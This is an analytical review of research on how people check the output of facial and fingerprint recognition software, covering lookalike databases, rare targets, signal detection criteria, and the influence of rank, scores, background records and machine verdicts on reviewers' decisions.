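Ageing explains some of the difference. The adult applicants' earlier photographs were almost ten years old on average. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* describes an experiment by Megreya and colleagues that isolated the effect of time. People found the right face among ten in 79% of cases when the photographs were taken on the same day, and in 58% when they were taken several months apart. But ageing can't make strangers look more like the applicant, and White and colleagues found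 that people erred about as often on target-absent lists, where everyone was a stranger.

Their explanation is that the passport software had found unusually similar strangers. It picked the eight innocent faces most like the target from more than a million photographs, whereas someone who assembles a test by hand picks from a few hundred.

A simple model shows how quickly the competition grows. Suppose strangers' similarity to the target follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the approximate similarity of the eighth-best stranger, the weakest candidate on an eight-item list.

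| People in the database | Similarity of the eighth-best stranger |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 |

The right person's photograph gets the same similarity score however many strangers are in the database. A genuine match with a score of 4 would score far higher than most of the list in a database of 100, but in a database of a million, all eight strangers on the list would score higher and the match wouldn't appear.

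The software measured these similarities, and a reviewer may see the faces differently. If it measured something that people can't perceive, a reviewer would find the strangers it selected no more like the target than strangers picked at random. If the correlation between the two kinds of similarity is *r*, a stranger at 4.3 on the software's scale will on average be at 4.3*r* on the reviewer's, or about 2.2 when *r* is 0.5. That is still a strong resemblance, about equal to the closest match among 50 strangers picked at random.

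People and software seem to find the same faces confusing. Mueller and colleagues cite Carragher and Hancock, who found that people's accuracy on a pair of faces was correlated with the software's similarity value for it, so both are likely to fail on the same pairs. A reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard against a false match. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* contrasts false matches with the software's other error, failing to match two photographs of the same person. A mask, an injury or bad lighting can cause that error, and a person can often see the cause at once, whereas a false match usually involves two people who look alike.

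Better software could make the reviewer's job harder. Cuellar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues suggesting that newer algorithms return more plausible wrong candidates. The technology has changed since White's experiments. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* reports a test in which accuracy rose from 68% for an algorithm made in 2015 to 96% for one made in 2017. Newer software will put the right person on the list more often, but that person may appear among closer lookalikes, and the reviewer's errors will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

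White and colleagues didn't vary the size of the database, so their argument that lookalikes contribute to errors depends partly on comparing their results with other experiments. Cuellar and colleagues cite a more direct test by Bergold and Heaton, who studied lineups with fillers from databases of different sizes. With larger databases, people made more false identifications whether or not the culprit was present, and missed him more often when he was. White and colleagues also found that people judged lists for white applicants less accurately than lists for other applicants (48.1% against 52.3%), contrary to the usual finding that people are worse with faces of other ethnicities. They suggest this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, which gave the software more potential lookalikes to choose from when it searched for a white applicant. They made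 this comparison only after seeing the data.

The resemblance between faces explains fewer of the errors than the raw rates suggest, because each additional face on a list is another chance to make a mistake. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person errs on 10% to 30% of judgements about a single pair of unfamiliar faces. If a reviewer has an independent probability of only 8% of wrongly accepting each of eight strangers, about half of all target-absent lists will produce a false alarm. On the same assumption, the 30% false alarm rate for Bruce's ten faces corresponds to about 3.5% per face. The strangers that the software selected may therefore have been roughly twice as likely to fool people as the ones in the older test.

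### Poor images and long lists

Passport photographs are about the best photographs of strangers available, but police often search with a dark or blurred frame from a security camera. Cuellar and colleagues tested how such images affect the software's output, using synthetic faces and no human reviewers. They searched a database of 167 faces for 83 people who were in it and 84 who weren't, then repeated the searches after changing the brightness, contrast, blur, resolution or angle of the face.

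As the images got worse, the software missed the right person more often, with low resolution having the largest effect, but it also returned fewer wrong people. False positives were most common with images close to their original quality, probably because clear images produce higher similarity scores for strangers as well as for true matches. The software returned only faces that scored above a fixed threshold, so bad images led to shorter or empty lists, which can alert reviewers to a problem in a way that lists of fixed length can't.

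Cuellar and colleagues warn that other studies, with different databases and thresholds, found more false positives when images were blurred or coarse. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the system. They also found that searches for Black people, particularly Black women, often produced more false positives than searches for others. Reviewers would have more chances to pick an innocent person in those searches, even if they judged every candidate with equal care.

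Reviewers who ask for a longer list, fearing that the right person has dropped out of the top eight, may make more errors. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested the effect of list length on people with and without experience of reviewing faces. With 100 images, both groups raised more false alarms, found the right person less often, took longer and felt less confident than with shorter lists. The response times suggested that people who recognised the target did so quickly, and that those whose search failed made error-prone guesses.

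More false alarms together with fewer hits don't prove that long lists tire people out, because a reviewer who never tires would show the same pattern. A change of criterion wouldn't explain it, since that would move both in the same direction, but the length of the list could. Suppose a reviewer follows the best-above-criterion rule from the previous section, again with a criterion of 2, and the evidence for the right person has a mean of 3. The reviewer would pick the right person from 82% of target-present lists of eight but only 67% of lists of 100, because one of the 99 strangers is more likely to look better than the right person. False alarms would rise too, as the previous section showed. Accuracy on real lists shouldn't fall as fast as this model implies, since the candidates further down resemble the target less than those at the top.

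A longer list helps only if it contains enough extra targets to make up for these losses. If the right person is in the top eight 90% of the time, the reviewer in this example will find 74% of all targets with the short list (82% of 90%). Even if a list of 100 always contained the right person, the reviewer would find only 67%.

### When true cases are rare

White and colleagues put the target on half of their lists because they had limited time with the passport staff and needed enough cases to measure accuracy. At work, the same staff would go through hundreds of lists between true matches. Research on visual search suggests that the rarity of targets affects whether people notice them.

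Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, found a similar effect when people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, a task like checking a passport at a border. According to Mueller and colleagues, participants missed 25% of the mismatched pairs when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were.

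Matches are rare on candidate lists, which should push reviewers towards saying "none of these". *You shall not pass* reports an experiment in which either matches or mismatches made up only 20% of the pairs. People made more errors on each type when it was the rare one.

Experienced readers of mammograms also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, they missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancers were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Because the images were the same, the cancers can't have been harder to see in one setting than in the other. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four women in 1,000 screened in North America have cancer, which is close to the estimated rate of passport fraud.

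Even when targets are common overall, a particular kind of target can be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been hard to recognise, but the gap is very large. It suggests that reviewers who see plenty of true cases could still overlook an unusual kind.

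These figures make the effect on face matching look more certain than it is. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that two other studies, by Bindemann and colleagues and by Baker and Bindemann, found no significant difference in performance when mismatches were rare. In the experiments by Bindemann and colleagues, people detected mismatches equally well whether 2% or 50% of the pairs were mismatched.

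### Stricter, or less able to tell the difference?

People could miss rare targets because they have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting one or because they have become worse at telling targets from non-targets. The miss rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, but only a stricter criterion should also reduce false alarms.

We can use Papesh and Goldinger's result to estimate how much false alarms should fall when mismatches are rare. A rise in misses from 25% to 50% lowers z(H), the z-score of the hit rate, by 0.67. If only the criterion changed, z(F), the z-score of the false-alarm rate, must fall by the same amount. A person who wrongly called 20% of genuine matches "different" when mismatches were common would then do so about 6% of the time when mismatches were rare.

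Some increase in misses is what a sensible reviewer should produce. Let *p* be the share of items that are true cases. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible, and regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′.

When half the items are true, the logarithm is zero and so is the criterion. As true cases get rarer, the criterion rises. Applied to the reviewer from the first section, who has a d′ of 2.56, the formula gives these rates:

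| True cases | Criterion | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 34% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1.79 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 400 | 2.34 | 85% | 0.01% |

This reviewer can tell true cases from false ones equally well in every row. When one case in 400 is true, the reviewer makes the fewest errors overall by missing 85% of the true cases. Real people shift less than this. Wolfe's searchers missed 30% rather than 70%, though the two tasks may differ in difficulty.

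The shift is a mistake only when a miss does more harm than a false alarm, as it does in cancer screening. The reviewer should then multiply the odds (1 − p)/p by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If 1% of items are true cases and a miss is 99 times as bad, the best criterion returns to zero. Reviewers who still try to be right as often as possible will miss cases that the screening is meant to find.

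Most of the evidence suggests that people change their criterion. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rare targets typically lead to fewer hits and fewer false alarms, as a stricter criterion would. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* lists three face-matching studies that found a shift in criterion, including Baker and Bindemann's, which found no significant difference in performance. In *You shall not pass*, the same confidence point shifts slightly sideways between the ROC curves of groups that saw different proportions of mismatches, which also suggests a change in criterion.

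But people who rarely find anything also search less thoroughly. Cox describes a lower "quitting threshold", meaning they give up sooner when they haven't found a target. A searcher who stops before looking at the part of an image that contains the target has no evidence about it, so discriminability falls, and lowering the criterion won't recover the target. Some misses are slips, in which people answer too fast and would change the answer if they could. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

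How much each cause matters probably depends on the material. A reviewer comparing two photographs has little opportunity to quit early, so a change of criterion may explain nearly all the errors. With a list of 100 faces or a very long conversation, a reviewer who has found nothing all week may stop before reaching the one face or passage that matters.

### Raw streams and flagged queues

A machine's selection doesn't necessarily make true cases common. The passport software runs a search for every applicant and always returns candidates, so review staff see true cases about as rarely as they would without it. The facial examiners receive only the applications that review staff found suspicious, so they should see true cases much more often.

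White and colleagues suspect that officers are much less accurate at work than people were in their test. They are probably right about misses, but research on rare targets suggests that false alarms are less common at work. An officer who picked somebody from about half of all target-absent lists, as people did in the experiment, would send about 30 innocent applicants a day to the specialists. A passport office is unlikely to work that way for long. Officers are probably much stricter at work, and if so, they accuse fewer innocent people and let more fraudulent applications through than the experiment implies.

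Flagging can greatly raise the share of true cases among the items people review. Clinicians confirmed 23% of the flagged Ash conversations they reviewed, compared with 1% of a random sample. At the higher rate, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.56 who follows the formula above would miss 21% of true cases instead of 70%.

However, a filter also removes the innocent items that are easiest to dismiss. It keeps those that resemble true cases, just as a passport search lists faces that resemble the applicant. Discriminability will therefore be lower in the queue than in the raw stream. If it fell from 2.56 to 1.5, the same reviewer would miss 52% of the true cases in the queue, which would remove most of the benefit of making true cases more common.

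## Do rank, score and background information change the verdict?

When White and colleagues tested passport staff, they shuffled the candidates so that the staff could not tell which face the software had ranked first. Reviewers at work usually can tell, and they may also see each candidate's score and some background, such as an age or a criminal record.

Rank, score and background information could affect a decision at different points. A high rank might make a reviewer look longer at a candidate, and a high score might make the face seem more like the target. A criminal record might turn a doubtful "no" into a "yes" even if the face looks no more similar. One effect doesn't guarantee another, since a reviewer can look longer at the top candidate and still reject it.

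Psychologists use the term contextual bias when facts irrelevant to whether two images match influence the judgement, and automation bias when a person gives a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Because a good system's output deserves a lot of weight, showing that a score changed someone's answer is not enough to show automation bias.

### Fingerprint lists with the match in different places

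Dror and Wertheim ran three experiments on 23 fingerprint examiners, all qualified to testify in court, who didn't know that some of the lists in their casework were a test. In the first experiment, each examiner received 160 crime scene prints of medium or low quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20. The examiners had to compare every candidate with the print and call it an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

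The researchers put the true match first in the list, near the top (second or third), low down (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners got the same crime scene print with the match in different positions, so the difficulty of the print couldn't explain differences in results between positions. By Dror and Wertheim's own counts, about half the lists in this experiment (1,832 of 3,680) contained a match, though they describe most of the lists as having none.

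Examiners failed to identify 27.4% of the true matches, either because they excluded them or because they called them inconclusive.

| Place of the true match | Missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

The differences weren't statistically significant (p = .336). Each percentage comes from about 450 comparisons, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of a few points, but it rules out a large one.

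Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it came first in the list than when it came anywhere else. (The times for last place are too high because they include the time taken to submit the finished list.) The extra time doesn't seem to have helped overall, since examiners missed the match about as often when it came first as when it came last.

Dror and Wertheim then asked whether rank mattered more when examiners worked quickly. They fitted a model in which the odds of missing the match depend on the time *t* spent on it and on whether it came first (*T* = 1) or lower down (*T* = 0):

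log odds of a miss = 1.97 − 1.35*T* − 0.59 log *t* + 0.28*T* log *t*.

The last term was significant (p = .007), which means the effect of rank depended on how long the comparison took. When a comparison is so quick that the model predicts a 50% chance of missing a match lower down the list, it predicts about a 40% chance of missing one in first place. The gap shrinks as comparisons get longer and disappears where both predictions are about 29%. For still longer comparisons, the model predicts slightly more misses in first place. The curves cross close to the average miss rate, which explains how rank could matter for quick comparisons and have no visible effect on total misses.

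This is the main evidence that rank makes examiners overlook matches, and it isn't strong. Dror and Wertheim didn't control how long examiners spent on each print. Since examiners usually took longer over the first candidate, the matches they decided quickly in first place may have been unusually easy. That alone could explain why they made fewer errors on them. Dror and Wertheim also chose to compare first place with all other places combined only after seeing that the times differed mainly at first place. In their third experiment, which used new prints and also altered the scores, the place of the match had no significant effect on misses (p = .884) or times (p = .299).

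### Did rank or resemblance cause the false identifications?

Examiners rarely identified the wrong print, doing so 49 times in the first experiment, or in 0.09% of comparisons. These errors clustered in the first two places on the list. The odds of a false identification fell by about 35% with each step down a list of 10, and by about 42% with each step down a list of 20.

Some of the 49 errors were probably slips. In 37 cases the examiner had identified two or more candidates on the same list, although only one person could have left the print. After talking to examiners, Dror and Wertheim thought the likely cause was a double click or pressing the wrong button. The other 12 errors still cluster near the top of the list, but the trend is statistically significant only for lists of 10 (p = .007, against p = .090 for lists of 20).

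Another possible explanation is that examiners pick the innocent print at the top because of how it looks, even if they ignore its rank. The software ranks prints by similarity, so that print is usually also the one that looks most like the crime scene print.

Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors occurred on lists that also contained the true match. Examiners made four such false identifications on the lists of 20, all of candidates in the first two places, with the match further down. They argue that if resemblance were the cause, the examiners would have made these errors only on lists without the match.

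That doesn't follow, because examiners judged the candidates one by one and missed more than a quarter of the true matches whatever their rank. An examiner could easily accept a lookalike and then fail to recognise the match. All four errors are also among the possible slips. On each of those lists, the examiner had identified at least one other print, perhaps the right one.

The second experiment offers a better test. According to the description of its method, the researchers changed only the scores, but the results also compare lists in their original order with shuffled lists. Shuffling makes a print's rank unrelated to its resemblance to the crime scene print, so if resemblance explains the clustering, false identifications on the shuffled lists should be spread evenly from top to bottom.

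Examiners made 31 false identifications in this experiment, too few for Dror and Wertheim to analyse the shuffled lists separately, so they report the effect of place only for both kinds of list together. Their figures suggest, though only roughly, that errors clustered near the top of the shuffled lists too. On lists of 10, shuffling multiplied the odds of a false identification by about 3.4, so if half of the lists were shuffled, about 12 of the 16 errors came from them. The odds of an error also fell by about 70% with each place, which implies that roughly nine in ten errors were in the first two places. If the 12 errors on shuffled lists had been spread evenly, only two or three of them would have been in the first two places, and the odds could not have fallen nearly so steeply.

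The results for lists of 20 support the same conclusion. The odds of an error fell by about 97% with each place down the list, so nearly all of the errors must have been on the first candidate.

Resemblance is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Something about being at the top made a false identification more likely. Examiners may trust the ranking, but they also see the top candidate first. Dror and Wertheim cite research on consumer choice and product tasting in which people favoured the first option even when the order was random. Slips could also be more common at the start of a list, and the analysis of the second experiment doesn't separate them from real misjudgements.

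How much this matters depends on the laboratory's rules. These examiners had to finish the list even after finding a match, so they could still discover a better candidate further down. Dror and Wertheim note that some jurisdictions let examiners stop at the first identification. An examiner there who wrongly identifies a print near the top would not see the correct one if it is further down.

### Scores beside the prints

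In the second experiment, Dror and Wertheim also stretched the range of the scores on some lists, making the high scores higher and the low ones lower. If examiners relied on scores, this should have changed their answers. It had no significant effect on how often they missed the match (p = .186) or on false identifications on lists of 10 (p = .442). Lists of 20 showed a weak tendency towards more false identifications, which Dror and Wertheim describe as an effect although it falls short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .072).

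Shuffling had a clearer effect, this time on misses. When the match lost its original rank and score, the odds of missing it rose by nearly half (p = .004), and its average score fell from 2,936 to 1,539. Misses increased most for quick comparisons, and Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners tended to defer to high scores. That is plausible, but the match had lost both its rank and its score, so either could be responsible.

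In the third experiment, neither shuffling (p = .568) nor stretching the scores (p = .467) had a significant overall effect on misses. Scores do seem to have influenced the examiners, who spent longer on candidates with higher scores, but there is no consistent evidence that scores changed their conclusions. Dror and Wertheim's claim in their abstract that scores didn't affect the examiners is therefore too simple.

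Later accounts often overstate how clear the study's results were. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe it as showing that examiners more often identified whichever print was at the top of a randomised list. The first and third experiments found no such overall effect for true matches. The claim is probably right for innocent prints, but it relies on only 102 false identifications in about 165,600 comparisons across the three experiments, and some of those were probably slips. The prints also came from a database of just over 3,000 people, so close lookalikes would have been much rarer than in a national search.

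### Scores and criminal records beside faces

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether scores and background information affect how people match faces. They recruited 156 adults in the United States online, told them that the study compared two facial recognition programs, and analysed the answers of the 149 who hadn't guessed its real purpose. In each of two tasks, participants saw a surveillance image of a real criminal suspect and three candidates whom the software had supposedly found. The researchers had found the candidates through reverse image searches, and all three were presumably innocent. Participants rated how similar each candidate was to the suspect, from 1 to 7, and then chose one of the three or "none of them".

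In the first task, the candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned at random.

| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The ratings followed the scores, and the effect was moderate. The scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis didn't explain (partial η² = 0.10). But the choices didn't follow the scores (p = .938). Of the 149 participants, 110 (74%) chose a face, and their choices were split almost equally among the three.

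This combination is strange, because if participants really saw the face with a score of 98 as the best match, more of them should have picked it. The displayed score may have influenced their ratings without much changing how the face looked to them. The study may also have been too small to detect an effect on choices. With 110 people choosing, the true share who would pick the face with the top score could plausibly be as high as 43%.

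The scores may also have been too close together. A score of 84 out of 100 for the weakest candidate can make all three seem like good matches, so the scores may have encouraged participants to choose someone without helping them decide whom. Nobody saw the faces without scores, so this can't be checked.

In the second task, the researchers replaced the scores with background information, which they again assigned at random. They described one candidate as recently paroled after convictions for similar crimes, another as already in prison when the crime took place, and the third as a former member of the US Coast Guard.

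| Background shown | Average similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The background information affected choices much more than ratings. Of the participants, 84 (57%) chose somebody, and about half of those picked the man with the criminal record, compared with the third expected by chance (p = .002). The overall effect on ratings was small and just short of significance (partial η² = 0.02, p = .058), although participants rated the man with the criminal record as more similar than the Coast Guard veteran (p = .028).

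Twenty-two people chose the man who had been in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that these people noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. If so, information that should have cleared him may have counted against him.

The score and background tasks differed in more than the type of information given, so we can't conclude that background information influences people's choices and scores don't. All the faces in the score task were white and all those in the background task were black, while 69% of the participants were white. People usually find faces of another ethnicity harder to match, and outside information can have more influence on harder judgements. In a pilot test, the black candidates also looked somewhat less like their target than the white ones did, which may be why fewer people chose anyone in the background task.

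The order of the faces is also a problem. As Stewart and Kukucka describe the score task, the first face always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. Participants may have rated the first face highest because it came first. As in the fingerprint study, the effect of being first is mixed up with the effect of the machine's assessment. The background task avoids this flaw because the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions to faces in a fixed order.

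Many participants weren't paying close attention. When the researchers asked them afterwards which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude the rest but kept them, and argue that inattention probably made the effects look smaller than they are. In comments published with *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, one reviewer thought that keeping them undermined confidence in the results. The reviewer also objected that participants did each task only once, so they couldn't learn how reliable the software was, and that no list contained the right person.

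The study had no target-present list, so it can't show whether a true high score would have helped. But a random criminal record did lead people to accuse an innocent man, which agrees with other research. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment by Dror and Charlton in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In a study by Charman and colleagues, people saw more resemblance between a randomly chosen suspect and a composite picture of the culprit when they believed that two eyewitnesses had implicated him.

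The reviewer's job is to say whether the faces match. A man with a record of robberies may be more likely to have committed another, but if the record influences the reviewer's answer, a detective or jury may count it twice, once as a criminal record and again as part of a facial identification that seems independent of it.

### When the machine gives its own verdict

When a system gives only a score, the reviewer decides what counts as a match. Some systems also give a verdict that two images show the same person. At automated passport gates, for example, software compares the traveller with the passport photograph, and an officer supervises its decisions. Several experiments have imitated this by showing people pairs of faces with a verdict attached. Judging a pair is simpler than judging a list because there are no other candidates to compare, so it is easier to measure the verdict's effect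 on people's decisions.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) ran three experiments with 30 students each. The students saw 210 pairs of faces, of which 195 showed the same person. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. The researchers told students in the first experiment to ignore the labels, and those in the second to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

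| Correct answers | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore labels: same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Told to ignore labels: different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Told to check labels: same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Told to check labels: different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Even students who were trying to ignore the labels did worse when the label was wrong (partial η² = 0.13). The effect was larger when students were trying to check the labels (0.30). In the second experiment, students did no better than chance when a pair of different people was wrongly labelled.

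In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann built up the students' trust by showing no wrong labels during the first two-thirds of the task and, for the first third, telling students after each answer whether they had been right. Wrong labels then reduced accuracy, compared with right labels, by 25 percentage points for pairs of the same person and by 39 points for pairs of different people. The second figure is imprecise, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that part of the task. But it suggests that people are less prepared for a wrong label after a long run of correct ones, as a reviewer using a good system would see.

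Fysh and Bindemann thought the labels might draw attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with signal detection theory. Distraction should lower people's ability to tell matching faces from non-matching ones (discriminability), whereas a bias towards the label would change only how readily they call a pair a match (criterion).

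Researchers gave 376 volunteers a paper questionnaire with 12 difficult pairs and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" on each page, and were told either that a computer had made the decision or that a human had. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no information.

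| Label | Said "same" to true matches | Said "same" to different people | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The criterion moved with the label, but discriminability showed no reliable change. The effect was small, with a partial η² of about 0.06 for false matches, calculated from the published test statistic. On the seven-point certainty scale, the average answer moved by 0.39 points, enough to change some answers from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

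Fysh and Bindemann's results fit the same account. Applied to the averages from their second experiment, the formulas for d′ and c give a d′ of about 0.99 for pairs labelled "same" and 0.94 for pairs labelled "different", while the criterion rises from −0.54 to 0.06. The students could tell matches from mismatches about equally well with either label, but they required less evidence for an answer when the label agreed with it.

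In Howard and colleagues' experiment, human and computer labels influenced volunteers equally, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). "Automation bias" may be a misleading name for this effect, because people seem to respond to any answer already given, whether it came from a person or a computer.

### Did the aided person beat the machine?

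Adding a person to a machine should produce better decisions than the machine makes alone. Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested this in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, using five experiments with British adults recruited online. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces unaided, then another 84, equally difficult, with the computer's verdict shown on the screen. In most of the experiments, the researchers told them exactly how accurate the computer was and asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

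The verdicts came from a simulation based on a real face recognition system. The real system had classified every pair correctly, so Carragher and Hancock had to invent errors. In the first four experiments, they assigned these errors to the pairs the system had classified with the least certainty. The last column of the table gives the improvement in discriminability as Cohen's d, which expresses the change in units of standard deviation.

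| Machine's verdicts | Machine alone | People alone | People with machine | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 0.91 |
| Verdict and similarity value | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 1.28 |
| Accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 1.09 |
| Accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 0.71 |
| Errors on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 0.96 |
| Errors on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 0.83 |
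| Poor machine, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | not significant |
| Poor machine, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | not significant |

Accurate verdicts helped people a great deal, but people still did worse than the machine in every case. In the first experiment, a participant who copied every verdict would have scored 97.6%. Participants scored 83.5%, so they must have overruled about one in every six or seven correct verdicts. They also accepted many of the wrong ones. When the machine was wrong, their accuracy was 5 percentage points lower than without help on pairs of the same person, and 15 points lower on pairs of different people.

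Carragher and Hancock expected people to do better when the machine's mistakes were easy to spot. In the fifth experiment, one machine made errors only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants would have beaten the machine comfortably if they had corrected these errors and followed it on everything else. But they did no better than participants whose machine made errors on the hardest pairs, and their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the machine's verdict was wrong.

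In the study in the table's second row, participants could use a similarity value to see how close each pair was to the machine's threshold. The machine's errors were always on the pairs closest to the threshold, so anyone who used the values well would have known which verdicts to doubt. Participants improved slightly more with the values than without them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

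People were more accurate than the machine only when it was barely better than guessing, and then only because they were already more accurate without its help. The inaccurate machine didn't make them worse, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be right on "most" trials. They apparently noticed that it was unreliable and gave its verdicts little weight.

In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students were right on about 79% of the pairs labelled "same" or "different", slightly more often than the labels were (75%). But they would have scored 93% by answering "same" to every pair.

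### How much weight does a verdict deserve?

Under signal detection theory, the same habit could explain two results that seem to conflict. Howard's volunteers followed worthless labels, and Carragher and Hancock's participants ignored nearly perfect verdicts.

The previous section gave the best criterion for a reviewer who wants as few errors as possible. A machine's verdict acts like a change in the base rate. If matches and mismatches are equally common and the machine is right with probability *q*, a pair that it calls "same" has a probability *q* of being a match, and a pair that it calls "different" has a probability 1 − *q*. Putting these into the formula and subtracting gives the distance that the criterion should move between the two verdicts:

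2 ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)] / d′.

The machine's verdict should shift the reviewer's criterion more when the machine is more accurate, and less when the reviewer is more accurate. If the machine errs equally often on matches and mismatches, the size of this shift stays the same even when matches are more common than mismatches.

| Experiment | Labels correct | Actual movement | Best movement |
|---|---|---|---|
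| Howard and colleagues | 50% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore | 75% | about 0.3 | about 2.0 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check | 75% | about 0.6 | about 2.3 |

The figures for Fysh and Bindemann are approximate, because they come from group averages and leave out the unresolved pairs, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. By this standard, Howard and colleagues' volunteers gave the labels too much weight and the students gave them too little. Both groups moved some way towards the label, and whether that counts as automation bias depends on how good the label was. Howard's volunteers could not have known that their labels were worthless, so their response may have been reasonable.

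By the same reasoning, an ordinary person can add little to a very good machine. Participants in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment had an average d′ of 1.67 before any help. If someone with that d′ made errors independent of the machine's and used the best possible criterion, they would overrule the machine only when their own evidence against it was very strong. They would catch about 8% of its errors and reverse about 0.1% of its correct verdicts, raising accuracy from 97.6% to 97.7%. With the 92.9% machine, the gain would be about one percentage point.

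So the aided participants could have matched the best machine by trusting it more, but they could hardly have beaten it, however sensibly they behaved. Real reviewers may have even less to add, because they tend to make errors on the same faces as the software.

Human review can still be useful. The calculation assumes that the reviewer has only the information the machine has and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. A reviewer who notices that a photograph is damaged, or who finds other evidence, has information that the machine lacks. An organisation may also accept more errors overall to avoid a particular kind. But a person who only looks at the same two images again is a weak check on an accurate system.

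All of these experiments on pairs used students, paid volunteers or people recruited online. Specialists discriminate better, so a verdict should sway them less and they could add more to it. Stewart and Kukucka warn against assuming that specialists are immune to bias, citing a study of a mock crime scene in which misleading information influenced experienced investigators and students equally.

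### From a longer look to a different answer

Rank most clearly affects attention. In one experiment, fingerprint examiners looked longer at a true match when it was ranked first, but were no more likely overall to identify it. The rare false identifications also seem to fall more often on the top candidate, though it's unclear from the evidence whether this is because the machine ranked it highest or because it came first in the list. Spending more time on the top candidate is sensible if the ranking is good, but becomes a problem when it takes time away from candidates further down.

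There is no consistent evidence that numerical scores change the final choice, although people rated faces with higher scores as more alike and examiners looked longer at prints with higher scores. The published tests may have been poor at detecting an effect on choices, because Stewart and Kukucka's scores were close together and Dror and Wertheim's examiners made few false identifications. A score may also have more influence when it is far higher than the others on the list, but these experiments didn't test that.

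Explicit verdicts and background information, which both bear directly on the reviewer's decision, change the answer itself. "Same person" answers the question on the screen, and a record of similar crimes suggests an answer to the underlying question of whether this man committed the crime. A score of 90 does neither until the reviewer knows how often candidates with that score are the right person. A system that converts its scores into a word such as "match" is therefore likely to influence reviewers more, even though the word contains less information than the number.

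## What is lost when every item on the list is a suspect?

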